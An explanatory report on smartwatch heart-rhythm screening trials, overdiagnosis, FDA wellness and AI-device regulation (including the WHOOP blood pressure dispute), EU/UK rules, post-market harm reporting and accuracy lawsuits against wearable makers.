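Participants in the trial recorded an ECG when they had symptoms or received an alert, and two trained cardiac nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours, with a cardiologist available for suspected problems. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that the watch labelled at least one ECG as atrial fibrillation in 37 people, and doctors confirmed it in 20. Repeated recording helps explain the other 17 cases. Participants sent a median of 21 ECGs, and at Apple's specificity of 99.3%, about 14% of people without the condition would get at least one false label in 21 attempts if the errors were independent. Consumers who buy the same watch usually have no nurse to review their recordings and catch these errors.

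EQUAL was far too small to show whether the extra diagnoses prevented strokes. One patient in the watch group had a stroke, and none in the control group did. Emergency visits were slightly less common in the watch group (5.9% against 8.3%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. All diagnosed patients started anticoagulants.

A separate trial, ARTESiA (Healey et al., 2023), suggests how much people treated after an alert might gain. It compared the anticoagulant apixaban with aspirin in 4,012 people whose pacemakers or other implants had detected brief atrial fibrillation without symptoms. The yearly rate of strokes or clots elsewhere in the body was 0.78% with apixaban and 1.24% with aspirin, while the rate of major bleeding was 1.71% with apixaban and 0.94% with aspirin. Treating 1,000 such people with apixaban instead of aspirin for a year would prevent about five strokes or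 other clots and cause about eight major bleeds. Many patients would accept that tradeoff because strokes more often cause permanent disability, but it isn't a clear benefit for everyone.

If the extra cases in EQUAL responded the same way, doctors would have to monitor about 3,000 high-risk people to prevent one stroke or other clot per year of treatment, and the treatment would cause one or two extra major bleeds. The benefit could be larger, since a watch tends to catch longer episodes than an implant, and longer episodes carry more risk.

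Apple and Johnson & Johnson announced a trial in 2020 to test whether earlier detection of heart-rhythm problems could reduce strokes (MacRumors' *Apple Working With Johnson & Johnson on 'Heartline Study'* (2020)). According to *The Heartline Experience*, the study enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 and over and assigned them in a 3:1 ratio to groups with and without an Apple Watch. An app used health education and reward points to encourage participants to see a clinician after an alert. TCTMD reported in January 2026 that the investigators would present results at the end of March.

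Even Heartline has limited power to detect a reduction in strokes. If its watches led to extra diagnoses as often as those in EQUAL, and treatment worked as well as in ARTESiA, anticoagulants would prevent about nine strokes or other clots a year among roughly 25,700 people with watches. A group of that size and age would probably have well over a hundred strokes a year anyway. A non-significant result would therefore not rule out a small benefit.

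### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a real condition that would never have harmed the patient. It differs from a false alarm because the ECG is correct and a specialist would agree with the diagnosis. Doctors can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so they tend to treat everyone with the diagnosis. Researchers can only infer how common overdiagnosis is by comparing screened and unscreened groups.

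Two trials with other devices allow such a comparison. In the Danish LOOP trial (2021), doctors implanted heart monitors under the skin of some people aged 70 to 90 and followed them for about five years. In AMALFI, a British trial of 5,040 people with an average age of 78, researchers posted a 14-day ECG patch to half the participants (American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025)).

| Trial | Atrial fibrillation diagnosed, screened vs usual care | Strokes, screened vs usual care |
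|---|---|---|
| LOOP, implanted monitor | 31.8% vs 12.2% | 4.5% vs 5.6% (includes clots elsewhere) |
| AMALFI, posted patch | 6.8% vs 5.4% | 2.7% vs 2.5% |
| EQUAL, Apple Watch | 9.6% vs 2.3% | 1 person vs none |

In the LOOP trial, the monitors led to nearly 20 extra diagnoses per 100 people but only about one fewer stroke or other clot, and that reduction was not statistically significant. Even if the whole reduction was real, about 17 of every 18 extra diagnoses did not prevent a stroke or other clot during the trial. Some of those patients may have benefited later, but many probably had episodes too short or too rare to matter.

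Michiel Winter, EQUAL's senior investigator, told TCTMD that his team was happy to find about as much atrial fibrillation as earlier studies had with implanted monitors. Doing so without surgery is an achievement, but it also means that watches could reproduce LOOP's overdiagnosis in far more people.

In the more encouraging Swedish STROKESTOP trial, researchers invited people aged 75 or 76 to record handheld ECGs for two weeks. Over about seven years, 31.9% of those invited died or had a stroke, another clot or serious bleeding, compared with 33.0% of those not invited. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that brief screening can do slightly more good than harm at that age.

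### Advice for high-risk and low-risk users

Official advice on screening people without symptoms for atrial fibrillation differs. In 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults aged 50 and over. European guidelines favour screening from age 75, or from 65 for people with another risk factor for stroke, though Winter says they don't specify how to screen.

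The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 might gain more from screening than the very old, who are frailer and bleed more easily. Jared Bunch, a Utah cardiologist on Heartline's executive committee, told TCTMD that wearables are "extremely valuable tools" for diagnosing people over 65 with conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure. He also expects diagnosis to improve survival, though EQUAL did not show that it does.

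Many users are younger and have no risk factors, which makes them harder to advise. The average age in the Apple Heart Study was 41. Across the 26 studies in *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, the median age was 66.5 and about 11% of patients had atrial fibrillation. A 40-year-old man with confirmed atrial fibrillation and no other risk factors scores zero on CHA₂DS₂-VASc, and guidelines advise against anticoagulants for him. Confirmation could still help a doctor explain his palpitations or find a cause such as an overactive thyroid or heavy drinking. If he feels well, though, weeks of monitoring are unlikely to change his treatment.

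Doctors disagree more about people just above that level. US and European guidelines recommend considering, but not necessarily prescribing, anticoagulants for men who score 1 and women who score 2, according to epocrates' *ESC Congress 2026* (2026). In August 2026, the SINGLE-AF trial in South Korea strengthened the case for treatment. It assigned 1,803 such patients to an anticoagulant or none. The European Society of Cardiology reports that after two years, 0.5% of the treated group had suffered a stroke, another clot, major bleeding or death from cardiovascular disease, compared with 1.5% of the untreated group. That is roughly 18 events, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial enrolled people with atrial fibrillation, so it doesn't justify treating someone based on an unconfirmed alert.

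Some patients do better without anticoagulants. In ENRICH-AF, which enrolled people with atrial fibrillation who had previously bled inside the skull, the anticoagulant edoxaban increased major bleeding and did not reduce strokes (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). Users should therefore not start an anticoagulant, or take a relative's, because of an alert.

For a user without symptoms, a sensible first response to an alert is to sit still, record a watch ECG if the device has that feature, repeat it if the result is inconclusive, and send the recording to a clinician. People over 65 or with risk factors have the most reason to press for longer monitoring if the first ECG is normal. Chest pain, fainting, severe breathlessness or signs of a stroke, such as a drooping face or sudden weakness in one arm, require emergency care whatever the watch displays.

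## Which products must be reviewed before sale

Apple needed the FDA's permission to offer irregular-pulse alerts and ECGs to Americans, but it can show a resting pulse or a readiness score on the same watch without that permission. The law treats these features differently mainly because of what the company says each one is for.

### Intended use

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting how the body works. The FDA infers that intent from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. A disclaimer counts as evidence of intent but isn't conclusive.

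Most moderate-risk devices need clearance. The company usually files a 510(k), a notification showing that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that they are safe and effective.

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded software intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. For wellness hardware, and for wellness software that refers to a disease, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026). The FDA can change that policy by revising its guidance, while only Congress can repeal the exclusion.

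### What counts as a wellness product

The FDA's current policy is *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document that replaced a 2019 version on 6 January. The policy covers low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness.

Wellness claims can concern fitness, sleep, stress or weight without mentioning any disease. A company may also claim that healthy habits "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic disease, or help people live well with one, if the link is well accepted. For example, an app that encourages exercise can mention high blood pressure. A watch that estimates blood pressure can't make the same claim. FDA officials explained at an online town hall that wellness products with disease-related claims do not sense body measurements.

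A product fails the low-risk test if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific controls, such as a laser. The guidance also has six conditions for wearables that estimate body measurements:

- The device is non-invasive and isn't an implant.
- Its technology poses no safety risk that calls for specific regulatory controls.
- The company doesn't intend it for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease.
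- The company doesn't intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
- Its claims, functions and outputs don't prompt or guide specific clinical action.
- It shows values that mimic clinical ones only if they have been validated.

A wearable that meets these conditions can display numbers, ranges and trends and relate them to sleep, stress or recovery. The company must not call these outputs "medical grade" or compare them with diagnostic thresholds.

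The FDA states that a product covered by its wellness policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective. The agency's list of acceptable wellness claims includes improving the flow of qi, a life energy in traditional Chinese medicine that no instrument can measure.

### A warning that cannot name the problem

Wellness products may suggest that a user see a health professional when a reading falls outside the range for wellness use. The suggestion must not name a disease, describe the reading as abnormal, include a clinical threshold or recommend treatment. It also must not be part of ongoing monitoring meant to manage a disease.

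At the town hall, Aneesh Deoras of the FDA gave a sample notice: "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days", followed by advice to check with a doctor if this is unexpected. Doctors generally use 100 beats a minute as the threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rate. A wellness app may send its notice at that threshold, but it should not display the number 100 or the word "tachycardia", or use colours or sounds that suggest the reading is abnormal. The app can display 100 if the user chose it as their own limit.

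The app can still show the user's pulse. Someone who sees 108 can ask a chatbot what it means and learn the word "tachycardia" within seconds. Keeping the possible diagnosis out of the notice therefore doesn't hide it from the user, and the restriction also removes details that could help them decide how soon to call a doctor.

| Output | Likely status in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse during a run | Wellness | Concerns exercise only |
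| "Your resting heart rate was high" and a suggestion to see a doctor | Wellness | Names no condition or threshold |
| The same notice with "possible tachycardia" | Medical device | Names a condition |
| Blood pressure shown as part of a recovery report | Wellness, if validated | Makes no medical claim |
| "Possible hypertension" | Medical device | Names a condition |
| Glucose from a sensor with microneedles | Medical device | Pierces the skin |
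| A recommended insulin dose | Medical device | Guides treatment |

Some current features are harder to classify. Google describes its insulin-resistance trend as a wellness feature, but the FDA's guidance rules out references to "clinical conditions", a term it doesn't define. A company could argue that insulin resistance is a normal bodily variation that exercise can improve. A doctor might reply that most users care about it mainly because of the risk of diabetes.

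### The dispute over WHOOP

The blood pressure rules changed after a dispute between the FDA and WHOOP, which makes fitness bands without screens. In 2025 WHOOP introduced Blood Pressure Insights, which gave users a daily estimate of their systolic and diastolic pressure from measurements taken during sleep. Users first had to calibrate it with a cuff. The company met FDA staff twice in May and sent a letter in June arguing that the feature was not a medical device.

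The FDA disagreed in a warning letter of 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). It argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension", regardless of the company's disclaimers. It also objected to a gauge that used green, yellow and orange to indicate a target range. WHOOP's website had promised "medical-grade" insights, and the agency cited evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

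In the letter, the FDA also explained how a wrong reading could cause harm. A person with hypertension might get a falsely low reading from the band and believe their blood pressure was normal. Because of the band's reading, a doctor who then correctly measured high blood pressure might attribute it to "white coat" hypertension, a rise caused by nerves in the clinic. Treatment could then come too late to prevent a stroke or kidney damage. For this reason, the FDA concluded that the feature was not low risk even if WHOOP intended it only for wellness.

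WHOOP responded in *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* that it had designed the feature to show how blood pressure relates to sleep, stress and exercise. It argued that the Cures Act therefore excluded the feature, and that users saw clear warnings not to base medical decisions on it. In August, WHOOP refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The company knew the clearance process because it had already obtained clearance for its ECG feature, according to HLTH (2025).

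Some specialists thought the FDA's legal argument went too far. In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) pointed out that the agency had long allowed wellness products to measure heart rate and blood oxygen, which are also associated with disease. Errors in those readings can have serious consequences too. The medical-device consultant Karow made the same point about bathroom scales in *WHOOP, There It Is* (2026). Nobody regulates scales as devices, even though doctors use weight to diagnose obesity.

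These comparisons show an inconsistency, but they don't show that blood pressure estimates are safe. The FDA could have resolved it by asking for more evidence about blood oxygen. Karow also found weaknesses in WHOOP's position. The feature needed a medical cuff for calibration, which suggested that it was serving as a medical device, and WHOOP sold it only in its most expensive subscription, alongside features the FDA had cleared.

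The agency changed its policy in January 2026, less than six months after the warning letter. In one example from the new guidance, a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess activity and recovery qualifies as a wellness product if its blood pressure values are validated. The agency issued the guidance in final form without a formal comment period, according to the law firm Covington.

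WHOOP removed its claims of "medical" or "clinical" grade for the feature. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company also adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that users wouldn't think it was classifying their blood pressure clinically. On 17 June 2026 the FDA closed the case in a short letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), stating that it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified". The decision doesn't cover later changes or other products. The letter doesn't mention the feature's accuracy, so it gives users no new reason to trust the readings.

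### A displayed number and a cleared alert

Apple had to submit the validation study for its hypertension notification to the FDA because the alert names a disease, and the agency published a summary. Aktiia, a much smaller company, also obtained clearance in 2025 for a blood pressure monitoring system.

A company can sell a product that displays blood pressure as wellness information without first submitting a study, even though a falsely normal reading is more likely to reassure someone than the absence of an alert.

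The law treats these two products differently because their intended uses differ. Apple tells users that they may have hypertension, so it must prove that it can do this well enough. The wellness company promises only information about recovery. But a user with a family history of strokes will probably read 126/80 as a blood pressure result, whatever heading it appears under.

In its letter to WHOOP, the FDA was most concerned about falsely normal blood pressure readings, which show no warning signs. Karow asks what harm there is in someone with hypertension getting an idea of their blood pressure, since they would probably seek proper testing if they saw warning signs. That is a fair defence only of falsely high readings.

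Buyers can most easily tell the two kinds of product apart by looking up the specific feature in the FDA's published list of authorised devices that use wearable sensors. Advertising is less helpful because, although a wellness company can't claim clinical accuracy, many buyers won't notice that the claim is missing.

### Does the policy deal with wrong numbers?

The main criticism of the policy is that its risk questions are about physical hazards. A watch that shines a harmless green light into the skin passes all three, however inaccurate its readings. In an example about exercise tracking, the FDA acknowledges inaccuracy as a risk but still treats the product as low risk because the company makes no claims about disease.

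The guidance also advises companies to consider whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type. The FDA used this advice against WHOOP in 2025 because the agency regulates blood pressure monitors, and the advice remains in the 2026 version. At the town hall, the agency said it still regulates non-invasive blood pressure devices unless they are intended solely for wellness, so a company's stated purpose helps determine whether two products are of the same type.

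The policy's main protection against wrong numbers is its condition that values be validated. A band that displays an untested blood pressure estimate doesn't meet this condition, so it doesn't qualify as a wellness product, and the FDA could take action against the company. The condition formally adds a requirement for measurements that wellness products could already display, such as blood oxygen, but for blood pressure it replaces a review before sale.

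Deoras of the FDA told a town hall that "there are no specific requirements for validation". Companies can test their products themselves or publish results in a journal. The agency encourages them to consider recognised standards and make their results public, and may ask for a summary if they don't publish them.

A company could test a calibrated band on 30 healthy employees in their twenties while they sit still, and end the test an hour after calibration. If the mean error was 1 mmHg, the company could consider the band validated. The policy sets no minimum number of people, age range, time since calibration or maximum error that would rule this out. Yet the result would be little evidence of the band's accuracy for a 68-year-old whose blood pressure changes after a new prescription.

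The FDA also doesn't enforce registration for wellness products, so it may not know that the band exists and might never see the study. Users have even less protection with readiness and stress scores, because these don't resemble any value that doctors use and the condition apparently doesn't apply to them.

Covington also points out that companies must validate clinical-looking values but can't advertise clinical accuracy, which makes it hard to tell customers that the testing was good. A company that spent millions on a careful study could end up making much the same claims as one that tested 30 employees. Publishing the study would help, but few buyers will read it.

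The criticism is therefore largely right about blood pressure. The FDA recognises in its policy that a wrong reading matters, but it lets each company decide how much evidence is enough. It could fix much of this without returning to full review by specifying who must take part in a validation study, how long after calibration the study must continue, and which errors the company must publish.

### The case for lighter rules

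Marty Makary, who was FDA commissioner in January, presented that month's changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In a television interview quoted by Karow, he said companies could offer products that are "simply providing information" without FDA regulation. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Congress the previous June that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. WHOOP argued that its members should be able to see data about their own bodies.

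Reviewing every feature would add expense and delay. A company that wants to show users how alcohol affects their overnight pulse would have to pay for a submission and wait for a decision, even though a mistake would rarely hurt anyone. Small companies might drop useful features, and large ones might release them later. Wellness products have displayed heart rate for years, and many people find it useful for exercise.

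The argument is weaker for blood pressure, because hypertension usually has no symptoms that would alert users to a wrong reading. Apple and Aktiia also showed that companies can get clearance, but their success doesn't show how many others gave up. Nobody has measured how much benefit the old policy prevented or how much harm the new one causes. Testing a random sample of wellness bands against cuffs in older adults would at least show how accurate the bands that companies call "validated" are.

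### Where chatbots fall

The wellness guidance doesn't directly address AI. An AI coach that discusses only sleep, exercise and diet can plausibly use the wellness exclusion. FDA officials said at the town hall that software may qualify even if its wellness recommendations use readings from a separate glucose monitor. Dexcom added a generative AI feature of this kind to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said it did not need to submit the feature for review, MedTech Dive reports.

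The Cures Act also excludes some software that helps make medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised the same day as the wellness guidance, says the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) confirms that the new version keeps this legal framework. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

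The most significant changes concern how specific a recommendation to a professional can be, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). These changes don't help a company whose chatbot advises patients. If a doctor and a patient ask the same model whether a drug could explain a slow pulse, only the version sold to the doctor can qualify for this exclusion.

In practice, patients can get such advice from commercial chatbots, which MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 were outside the FDA's purview. Their makers usually present them as general tools or sources of information and deny that they diagnose disease. The law can therefore protect doctors more than patients, even though doctors are better able to spot a mistake.

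The FDA began to consider these products more fully in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it put out for discussion on 18 August 2026. The agency is seeking comments on the paper, which does not change policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper leaves open which chatbot functions are devices. That is the most important question for a company selling a health coach.

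Under the FDA's discussion paper, a device's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm an incorrect output could cause. Telling someone to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy carries little risk. Advice about chest pain or an insulin dose carries much more, even if the chatbot leaves the action to the user. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance.

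A conversation can also become riskier as it goes on. Suppose a user asks why their resting pulse has risen, and an AI coach suggests poor sleep or alcohol. The user then mentions tightness in the chest, and the coach recommends resting until Monday. The conversation has moved from wellness advice to triage. According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering whether to assess realistic conversations for this reason. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to check the answers.

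The agency proposes that developers test their products in stages, much as medical students are trained. Developers would first run benchmarks on the finished product, covering skills such as recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions and handling implausible measurements. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as by running the device on real cases without showing its answers to anyone involved in care, having trained actors play patients, or conducting a prospective clinical study.

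In the Oxford experiment, chatbots did worse with members of the public than with researchers. Tests with actors would check for this weakness, but actors know their script and may report symptoms more clearly than a frightened user would.

The agency would also allow an AI model independent of the developer to grade the answers. The grading rules would need to be written carefully, because the AI graders in the Macquarie University triage study often scored conditional advice as a missed emergency.

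The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this because studies before sale are expensive and test only one version of a product that will change. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, warns that the agency has been reluctant to make similar trades and that some of the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers. Early users would also bear more of the risk while the company collected the missing evidence.

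### Comments and a pilot

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber wants clear criteria with worked examples, and requirements that rise gradually with risk, so that a small difference in how a company describes its product doesn't lead to a much heavier regulatory burden.

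The Chamber also opposes treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It argues, correctly, that a tool that prepares information for a future appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. But it also wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it. Most consumer coaches have no such review, so one that gives advice about chest pain would rank as high risk by the Chamber's standard.

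Patient advocates want the agency to go further. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Regulating them as devices would be difficult under a law based on intended use, because a general chatbot can answer questions about chest pain even if its maker never advertised that ability.

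In the announcement of the discussion paper (FDA, 2026), Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device centre, said the agency wanted an approach that "safeguards patients and consumers" while advancing innovation.

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics, however, reports that the FDA cleared a language-model function from UpDoc in December 2025. The two statements may use different definitions. Innolitics says UpDoc's model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol governs the medical decisions under a clinician's supervision. The clearance therefore does not set a precedent for a consumer AI coach that itself decides what to recommend.

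A pilot called TEMPO lets some companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA plans to choose devices for use in ACCESS, a related programme from the agency that runs Medicare. TEMPO could reveal problems that benchmarks miss, but only if it records what happened to people who stopped using a product as well as those who kept using it.

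### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law also starts with the manufacturer's intended purpose, which the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines as the use the manufacturer describes in its labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Software intended to diagnose, monitor, predict or treat disease is a medical device, but software intended for lifestyle and well-being is not.

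The EU's Court of Justice had already considered an argument like the one the FDA used against WHOOP. *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), decided under an earlier directive, concerned a company that sold equipment for recording the brain's electrical activity but stated that the equipment was not for medical use. The court held that measuring a bodily process does not make a product a medical device unless the manufacturer intends a medical purpose.

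EU law classifies software with a medical purpose partly by the harm that could result if its information is wrong. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and higher if a bad decision could cause serious harm or death. Software that monitors bodily processes is also class IIa, or IIb if a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. For all these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before the manufacturer can apply a CE mark. Most other medical software is class I, which manufacturers can generally certify themselves.

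The EU's rules therefore address wrong information more explicitly than the FDA's three risk questions do, but only for products that already count as devices. A blood pressure display sold purely for well-being could avoid review in both places, but a hypertension alert could not. The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion for doctors' decision-support software. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving some software into lower risk classes.

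The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including requirements for data quality and human oversight. These generally apply to AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Device law still applies in the meantime, so the delay doesn't allow a company to sell a hypertension alert that hasn't been assessed.

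Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on the older EU directives and also regulate products according to their intended purpose. Software for direct diagnosis or for monitoring vital bodily processes is generally class IIa and needs outside assessment. Much other medical software is class I, which means the manufacturer declares the product compliant and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. A symptom-advice app could therefore need outside assessment in France but not in England. The British government said in 2022 it intended to move more software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts many devices with a CE mark, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules.

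## How harm is detected and who answers for it after sale

Many wellness products and chatbots reach the public without a review, so evidence of harm can only come after release. US law requires companies and hospitals to report suspected harm from medical devices, but the FDA doesn't enforce that duty for wellness products.

### How a device report reaches the FDA

The FDA receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if the malfunction happened again. RAPS gives the usual deadline as 30 calendar days.

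According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. They have the same deadline for serious injuries, which they report only to the manufacturer if they know who it is. Doctors' offices don't have to report, but doctors and patients can file voluntary reports through the MedWatch programme. The FDA publishes reports in a searchable database.

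A report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, and the database can't show how common a problem is. Ten reports would be alarming if a watch had 10,000 owners but might be coincidence if it had 10 million. The FDA warns that many events go unreported and that it lacks figures on how often people use each device.

In its January 2026 wellness guidance, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce harm-reporting rules for low-risk wellness products. If Congress has excluded wellness software from the definition of a device, its maker has no duty to report harm under these rules. The maker of a wristband may still have that legal duty, but the agency doesn't plan to check whether the maker complies.

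### Who would record a missed diagnosis

A hypothetical 58-year-old man feels pressure in his chest when he climbs stairs. He is about to call his doctor when his wristband's app shows a recovery score of 91 out of 100 and a chatbot message that his heart data look strong. He decides to wait. Nine days later he has a heart attack, which he survives with permanent damage.

| Who could report it | If the output came from a cleared device | If it came from a wellness product |
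|---|---|---|
| The patient | May report | May report |
| His family doctor | May report | May report |
| The hospital | Must report a suspected device-related injury | No duty that the FDA enforces |
| The company | Must report once it learns of a possible link | No duty that the FDA enforces |

Even mandatory reports depend on someone connecting the injury to the monitor. Hospital staff who treat a heart attack ask about pain, smoking and medication, and have little reason to ask about last week's recovery score. The hospital will have a record of the heart attack and the company will have the score, but probably nobody will compare them. If the patient complains to the company, its support staff may treat the message as a complaint about an app rather than a report of an injury.

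The wristband also showed no obvious malfunction, since it calculated the score as designed. The same problem can arise with a cleared product. Apple's hypertension feature missed most cases in the company's validation study, so one more missed case wouldn't suggest a fault.

The press reports some failures that official systems miss. The OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* is an entry in a database of AI incidents compiled from news articles. It classifies the heart grades that ChatGPT gave Fowler under both psychological harm and physical injury, although he was testing the product and nobody was injured. The database can show that a failure occurred, but it over-represents failures that interest journalists, so the man's heart attack would probably not appear in it.

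### No harm reports in 42 reviews

Researchers have done little to fill the gap. In a 2026 umbrella review, Kaplan and colleagues searched 42 earlier reviews of consumer wearables for adverse events or other unwanted effects. No review reported any such effects, or reported that researchers had looked for them and found none.

The reviews also described no formal method for collecting adverse events. Kaplan and colleagues infer that the underlying studies typically recorded a problem only if a participant volunteered it. They cite research showing that this can undercount adverse events by up to a factor of 20 compared with asking participants directly.

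Suppose a study harms 20 people, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting it. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that nobody does, so the study could easily record no harm. Underreporting by a factor of 20 is an upper limit and may not apply to wearables, so researchers can't estimate the true number of harms by multiplying the reports they have by 20.

Most of the research was also poorly suited to finding harm. Thirty-five of the 42 reviews examined accuracy, validity or reliability, and only seven targeted people with a health condition. A study in which healthy volunteers wear a watch on a treadmill for an hour can't show whether people skip doctor's appointments because of the watch. The search covered only reviews published by February 2023, so it missed newer work and may have missed harms recorded in individual studies. Given these limits, the lack of reported harm is not evidence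 that wearables are safe.

### What federal agencies can do

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive health claims without proving that anyone became ill. It used this power against the maker of the Instant Blood Pressure app. Liu and Liu write that FTC enforcement and a patchwork of state health-data laws govern many health technologies sold directly to Americans.

The FTC's power depends largely on what a company claims. The agency can demand the evidence if an advertisement promises readings "as accurate as a cuff", but it has less to challenge if the company promises only insight into recovery. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers.

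The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees consumer products that are not medical devices. The FDA notes in a footnote to its wellness guidance that it may consult the commission about which category a product belongs to. In January 2025, Fitbit agreed to pay a $12.25 million penalty for failing to report promptly to the commission that the battery in its Ionic fitness watch could overheat and burn people.

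The Consumer Product Safety Commission is much less familiar with hazards like falsely normal readings than with burns. There may also be a gap between the commission and the FDA. If a wristband is legally a medical device, the commission generally can't regulate it as a consumer product, even if the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules.

### Lawsuits about accuracy

State attorneys general can enforce consumer-protection laws, and many states also let buyers sue. For example, plaintiffs filed a proposed class action against Oura, which makes smart rings, in a US federal court on 20 August 2026, according to Evertiq's *Oura faces lawsuit over sleep tracking accuracy claims* (2026). Popa (2026), in *Oura sued over its 95% sleep accuracy claim*, reports that the company's Finnish parent is also a defendant.

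A proposed class action against Oura alleges that some of the company's sleep-stage results have "a coin flip's chance of being correct", citing a study that found 53.18% accuracy (Horne, 2026, *Oura's sleep tracking is under fire in a proposed class action lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want Oura to stop making the disputed claims and to pay affected customers.

What 53% means depends on how the study calculated it. If the ring had to choose among waking, light, deep and REM sleep, random guesses would be right 25% of the time, so the comparison with a coin flip is too harsh. But labelling the whole night "light sleep" could also score about 53%. The court will need to know whether Oura's 95% claim also covers sleep stages or only the easier task of telling sleep from waking.

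In another proposed class action, the plaintiffs dispute a Garmin smart scale's measurements of body fat and muscle mass (Levine, 2026, *Garmin Index S2 Smart Scale Accuracy Class Action*). In both cases the alleged loss is mainly financial. If 500,000 buyers had each overpaid by $20, the claim would be worth $10 million, even if none had been ill.

A lawsuit against Abbott, which makes glucose sensors, alleges a physical injury. *Abbott FreeStyle Libre 2 Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) describes a Louisiana woman's claims that her sensor showed a normal reading while her blood glucose rose to about 700 mg/dL, and that she developed diabetic ketoacidosis. This sensor is a medical device, not a wellness product. The allegations in all three cases are unproven.

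Lawsuits over chatbots have mostly involved mental health. Liu and Liu write that recent cases about chatbots and adolescent self-harm raise the question of whether developers can meet a duty of care. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed after a teenager's suicide. The judge didn't decide whether the chatbot caused the death, and a case about bad advice on chest pain would involve different facts.

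### Why the injured user might lose

If the man with the wristband sued, the company would probably point to a disclaimer that the product doesn't diagnose disease and argue that it had warned him not to rely on the score. His lawyer could reply that the company designed the score to guide daily decisions, and that its chatbot commented on his heart. A disclaimer therefore helps the company but doesn't necessarily defeat the claim.

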